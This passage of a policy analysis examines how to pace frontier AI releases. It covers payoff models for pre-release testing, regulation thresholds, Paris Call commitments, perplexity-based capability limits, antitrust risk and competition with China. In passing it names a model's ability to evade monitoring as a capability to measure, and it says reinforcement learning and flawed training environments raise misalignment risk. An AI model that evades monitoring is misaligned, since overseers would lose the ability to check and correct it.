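| A releases, B waits | +3.65, −2.65 | +3.65, −0.65 | −0.35, −2.65 |
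| Both release | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −4, −4 |

With no rule, each developer does better by releasing, whatever the other does. Both therefore release and get nothing, although each would have gained a day of revenue if both had waited. The voluntary rule doesn't change this, because a reward of two days' revenue is too small. Under the enforced rule, each developer does better by waiting, whatever the other does.

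Waiting becomes the best choice once the penalty or reward exceeds

C + X − V

where C is the deferred revenue, X is the business that moves to the rival and V is the value of the test to the developer. Here that is 3 + 3.65 − 4 = 2.65 days, or about $490 million for Anthropic. If the regulator catches only half of violations, the penalty has to be twice as large. California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

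The test may well be worth less than four days of revenue. If it has a 2.5% chance of preventing a failure that costs a quarter's revenue, it is worth 2.3 days. Each developer would then lose 0.7 days of revenue even if both waited, so neither would want the rule, and the penalty would have to exceed about $800 million. In that case, the rule would have to be justified by the harm a flawed model could do to other people.

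Developers also face this choice every few months, so a voluntary agreement has some chance of working. Suppose each developer keeps waiting as long as the other does, but never waits again once the other has cheated. Cheating gains a developer 3.65 days once, while cooperating gains it one day at every launch. Cooperation is worth more if each developer thinks the arrangement has at least a 73% chance of surviving to the next launch. But each also needs to be able to see whether the other did the test. For this reason, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls outside evaluators working inside each company "the key step for *verifiability*".

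### When regulation makes things worse

Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts model a population of developers in their 2020 paper *To Regulate or Not*. Developers are either safe or unsafe and tend to copy whichever kind is doing better, whereas each team in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model works out its best level of safety.

Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones, but each has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains. If the race is short, nearly all the money goes to the winner. Two safe developers each win half the time, so each gets half a prize on average. A safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer averages s(1 − p) prizes against a safe one and half that against another unsafe one.

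Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s. But safety spreads by copying only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), the level above which safe developers earn more than unsafe ones when each meets both kinds equally often.

If skipping a 30-day test cuts the time between releases from 90 days to 60, s is 1.5, and there are three cases.

| Chance of disaster for an unsafe developer | What most developers become | What would give developers the higher average payoff |
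|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Regulation helps only when the risk is intermediate. When the risk is lower, forcing everyone to be safe slows innovation, and that loss outweighs the benefit of avoiding disasters. Han and colleagues also find that in a long race, where steady income matters more than the final prize, policy should sometimes encourage more risk-taking.

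Two later papers from the same group compare remedies. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments Through Negative and Positive Incentives*, from 2021, finds that punishment can slow down unsafe developers but can also reduce innovation through over-regulation. Rewarding safe developers avoids that problem in several scenarios. *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development*, from 2022, studies a scheme that lets developers choose whether to pledge to be safe and punishes only those that break a pledge. The scheme works well in every short-race scenario the paper covers.

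The 33% threshold is far too high for frontier AI because welfare in the model means only the developers' average payoff. If a disaster also does outsiders harm worth ten times the value of the prize, the threshold falls to (1 − 1/1.5)/11, or about 3%. The 5% chance of a serious flaw used in earlier examples would then justify regulation. The warning about over-regulation still applies to products that can do little harm, which is a good reason to limit compulsory waits to the most capable models.

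SB 53 resembles the 2022 proposal in punishing developers that break their own safety frameworks, but its fines are far below the penalty needed in the payoff example.

### Developers and models that a rule could miss

A rule meant for everyone will still have gaps, and each remedy has a cost.

| Gap | Possible remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Companies or models below a size threshold | Base coverage on measured capability as well as size | More developers have to run a screening test |
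| Open-weight models | Require the same tests before anyone publishes the model | Fewer free models, and some developers publish abroad |
| Foreign developers | Cover anyone who offers a model to customers in the country, including cloud companies that host it | Customers may lose access, and people can still download copies |
| Models used only internally | Start the duty when staff first use the model | Slower research, and inspectors inside the company |
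| Companies that move abroad | Attach duties to the place of sale, not the head office | Repeated tests, unless countries accept each other's results |

A law that defines frontier models by training compute can cover the right company but miss some of its most capable models, depending on how regulators count that compute. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Lowering the threshold would bring in more weak models from small companies, so a capability test is the better trigger. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators are drafting a bill that would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities and let the government block unsafe ones. The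 bill's text was not public in September.

The federal framework leaves out open-weight models, but Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants federal standards that address them, followed by continuous testing and independent audits (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). Her framework doesn't yet specify penalties. A foreign developer could also put a model online without selling anything in the United States. A duty on large cloud companies not to host untested frontier models would reach most business customers, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from running a private copy.

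Amodei has proposed something like a review window for internal models. For a period after training a model that advances the frontier, a company would not use it to develop stronger AI. This would address the risk that a company withholds a model from customers but still gets most of the benefit from it. However, the company would temporarily give up one of a new model's most valuable uses, speeding up research, and outsiders would struggle to detect violations.

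A frontier developer has less reason to move abroad than a small firm has to choose the laxest sandbox. A developer that leaves the United States still wants American customers, so a rule based on where products are sold continues to apply. It could instead withdraw its products, as Meta did with some models in Europe, but few companies would give up the American market to avoid 30 days of testing.

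### Do compliance costs protect large companies?

Some assessment costs are the same for developers of any size. If testing and auditing each model cost $5 million, a developer that releases four models a year would spend $20 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Assessment cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $68 billion (Anthropic's pace in the third quarter of 2026) | 0.03% |
| $500 million | 4% |
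| $50 million | 40% |

Delay can hurt a small company more than a large one. A start-up with enough cash for one year uses up about 8% of it in a 30-day wait, while the same wait barely affects Anthropic's cash. Large developers may also persuade regulators to adopt the tests they already run, which would force newcomers to run the same tests.

高 reports that Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued that early restrictions on open models would leave the market to a few large companies with closed models. All three have a commercial interest in open models, but the figures above suggest that a uniform rule could have this effect.

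The argument is much weaker if the rule covers only frontier models. Training one usually costs far more than $5 million, so the cost of assessment will rarely determine whether a company can compete. A small firm that builds on someone else's model doesn't need to repeat the frontier tests, and it benefits if somebody has already done them properly.

A common fund for testing would remove most of the remaining unfairness. If every covered developer paid 0.05% of its revenue, a company with $50 million in revenue would pay $25,000 and one with $68 billion would pay $34 million. Large companies would subsidise tests of their rivals' models and would probably object. The fund is still better than exempting small companies, because a developer's low revenue doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

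### The Paris Call

Developers have also tried to agree on common standards themselves. On 9 November 2026, several governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclose known risks, build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, and support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

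The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories of the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies a day after the signing. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but neither includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

In the payoff table's terms, the Paris Call is a voluntary rule with no fixed reward or penalty. A signatory that waits for a test can still lose customers to Google, which promised nothing, or to another signatory that decides a test isn't "appropriate". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, which is a fair criticism where release decisions are concerned. The declaration may become more useful later, because signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.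 If several governments adopted the same standard, they could hold the companies to that promise.

### Shared limits on capability

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more ambitious proposal, under which laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports OpenAI's argument that shared rules would stop cautious laboratories from falling behind. The company says that pausing its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". Its proposal doesn't set a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify consequences for developers that break the rules.

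OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N words or word fragments that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every correct next word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would stop developers from training a model with a perplexity below a set figure.

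If all developers have to stop at the same perplexity, the leader stops first and the others catch up, whereas a 30-day wait for everyone would preserve its lead. The proposal therefore hurts whichever company is ahead the most and gives that company the strongest reason to cheat.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he publishes Anthropic's figures and offers to work on shared measures, but finds three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit.

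Perplexity does not capture progress made in reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. In Kaplan's examples, reported by 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining score, but o1 scored much higher on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, at 142.5 points to 127. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining score than o3 but a lower capability score, at 137 points to 149. A limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

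A developer could also make its perplexity look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any word containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but probably not every subtler one. If auditors caught one cheat in five, the penalty in the payoff example would have to exceed 13 days of revenue, or about $2.5 billion for Anthropic.

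Kaplan's third concern is that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

There is some evidence on how much a limit would slow progress. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) compares open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity and finds that their capabilities rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because developers that can't improve pretraining would work harder on everything else.

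Larsen and colleagues support a limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, but their main worry is that developers would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. Someone could also steal the unused methods.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to cheat on than one, and the last two are closer to the dangers that a limit should prevent. They also leave more room for argument about whether a developer has exceeded the limit, which makes an independent judge more important. The embedded evaluators Amodei proposed could be that judge, since they would already be checking whether each company keeps its commitments.

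### The risk under competition law

American competition law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. An agreement between rivals to delay releases temporarily reduces customers' choice, so it is legally risky even if the motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because it protected the public from unsafe work.

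Nine days after Amodei called for slower development, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a claim that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI down, possibly harming paying subscribers. Altman and Elon Musk had publicly welcomed Amodei's essay, but public support is much weaker evidence of coordination than a private agreement on release dates would be.

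AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

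Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose an antitrust exemption but would welcome official guidance. One points to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that restricted competition. Several suggest a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. The letter would reassure developers about the department's intentions, but customers could still sue. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves developers more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

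Government involvement best protects developers from antitrust liability when the government makes the rule. If a statute requires every developer to wait 30 days, they can comply without making an agreement with each other. Informal encouragement from officials offers much less protection. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies couldn't defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that government employees had known about it and tacitly approved.

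Until a statute exists, developers can reduce the risk by sharing test methods and incident reports but not launch dates or prices. Each can give its release plans to a government tester that doesn't share them with the other developers. Each can also publicly set its own limits, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed. Before agreeing to a joint delay, developers can check whether testers need the time. If they agree to wait 30 days but testing happens on only 10 of them, customers lose 20 days of competition and get no extra safety.

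### The argument from Chinese competition

The most common objection to any delay is that China will use it to catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but still calls for laws that would slow frontier AI development.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. The best Chinese models were still some months behind at the end of 2026.

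How much a 30-day wait before release reduces a developer's lead depends on whether its research continues during the wait. If the developer keeps training its next model while testers examine the finished one, every launch moves back by 30 days, but the delays don't accumulate. A seven-month lead in released models falls to six months and stays there, and the lead in research doesn't shrink. If the developer has to stop research during each wait, it loses 120 days of research a year with four launches. A Chinese rival that continued at its own usual pace would then close a seven-month gap in 21 months.

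American models are currently far enough ahead of Chinese ones that developers can delay a release for testing without losing their lead. The argument against delay is much stronger for a long halt in training, or a ban on using new models for research, if only American developers have to comply. Even a short release delay can lose sales to cheap Chinese open-weight models, though a customer that needs the strongest model has little reason to switch to one that is several months behind.

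A reciprocal Chinese commitment would weaken the objection further, but there isn't one yet. After a state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomes the hotline and wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Neither country has publicly promised to test models before release or to wait for the results, and each would have difficulty verifying the other's promise.

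A regulator could shorten the wait automatically if the gap fell below, say, three months. That would reassure developers, but it would weaken the tests when the race was closest and developers were most tempted to cut corners. It would be safer to keep the test the same length and run more of it during training. In the earlier 30-day timetable, this cut the delay to sales to 14 days, a small part of even a three-month lead.
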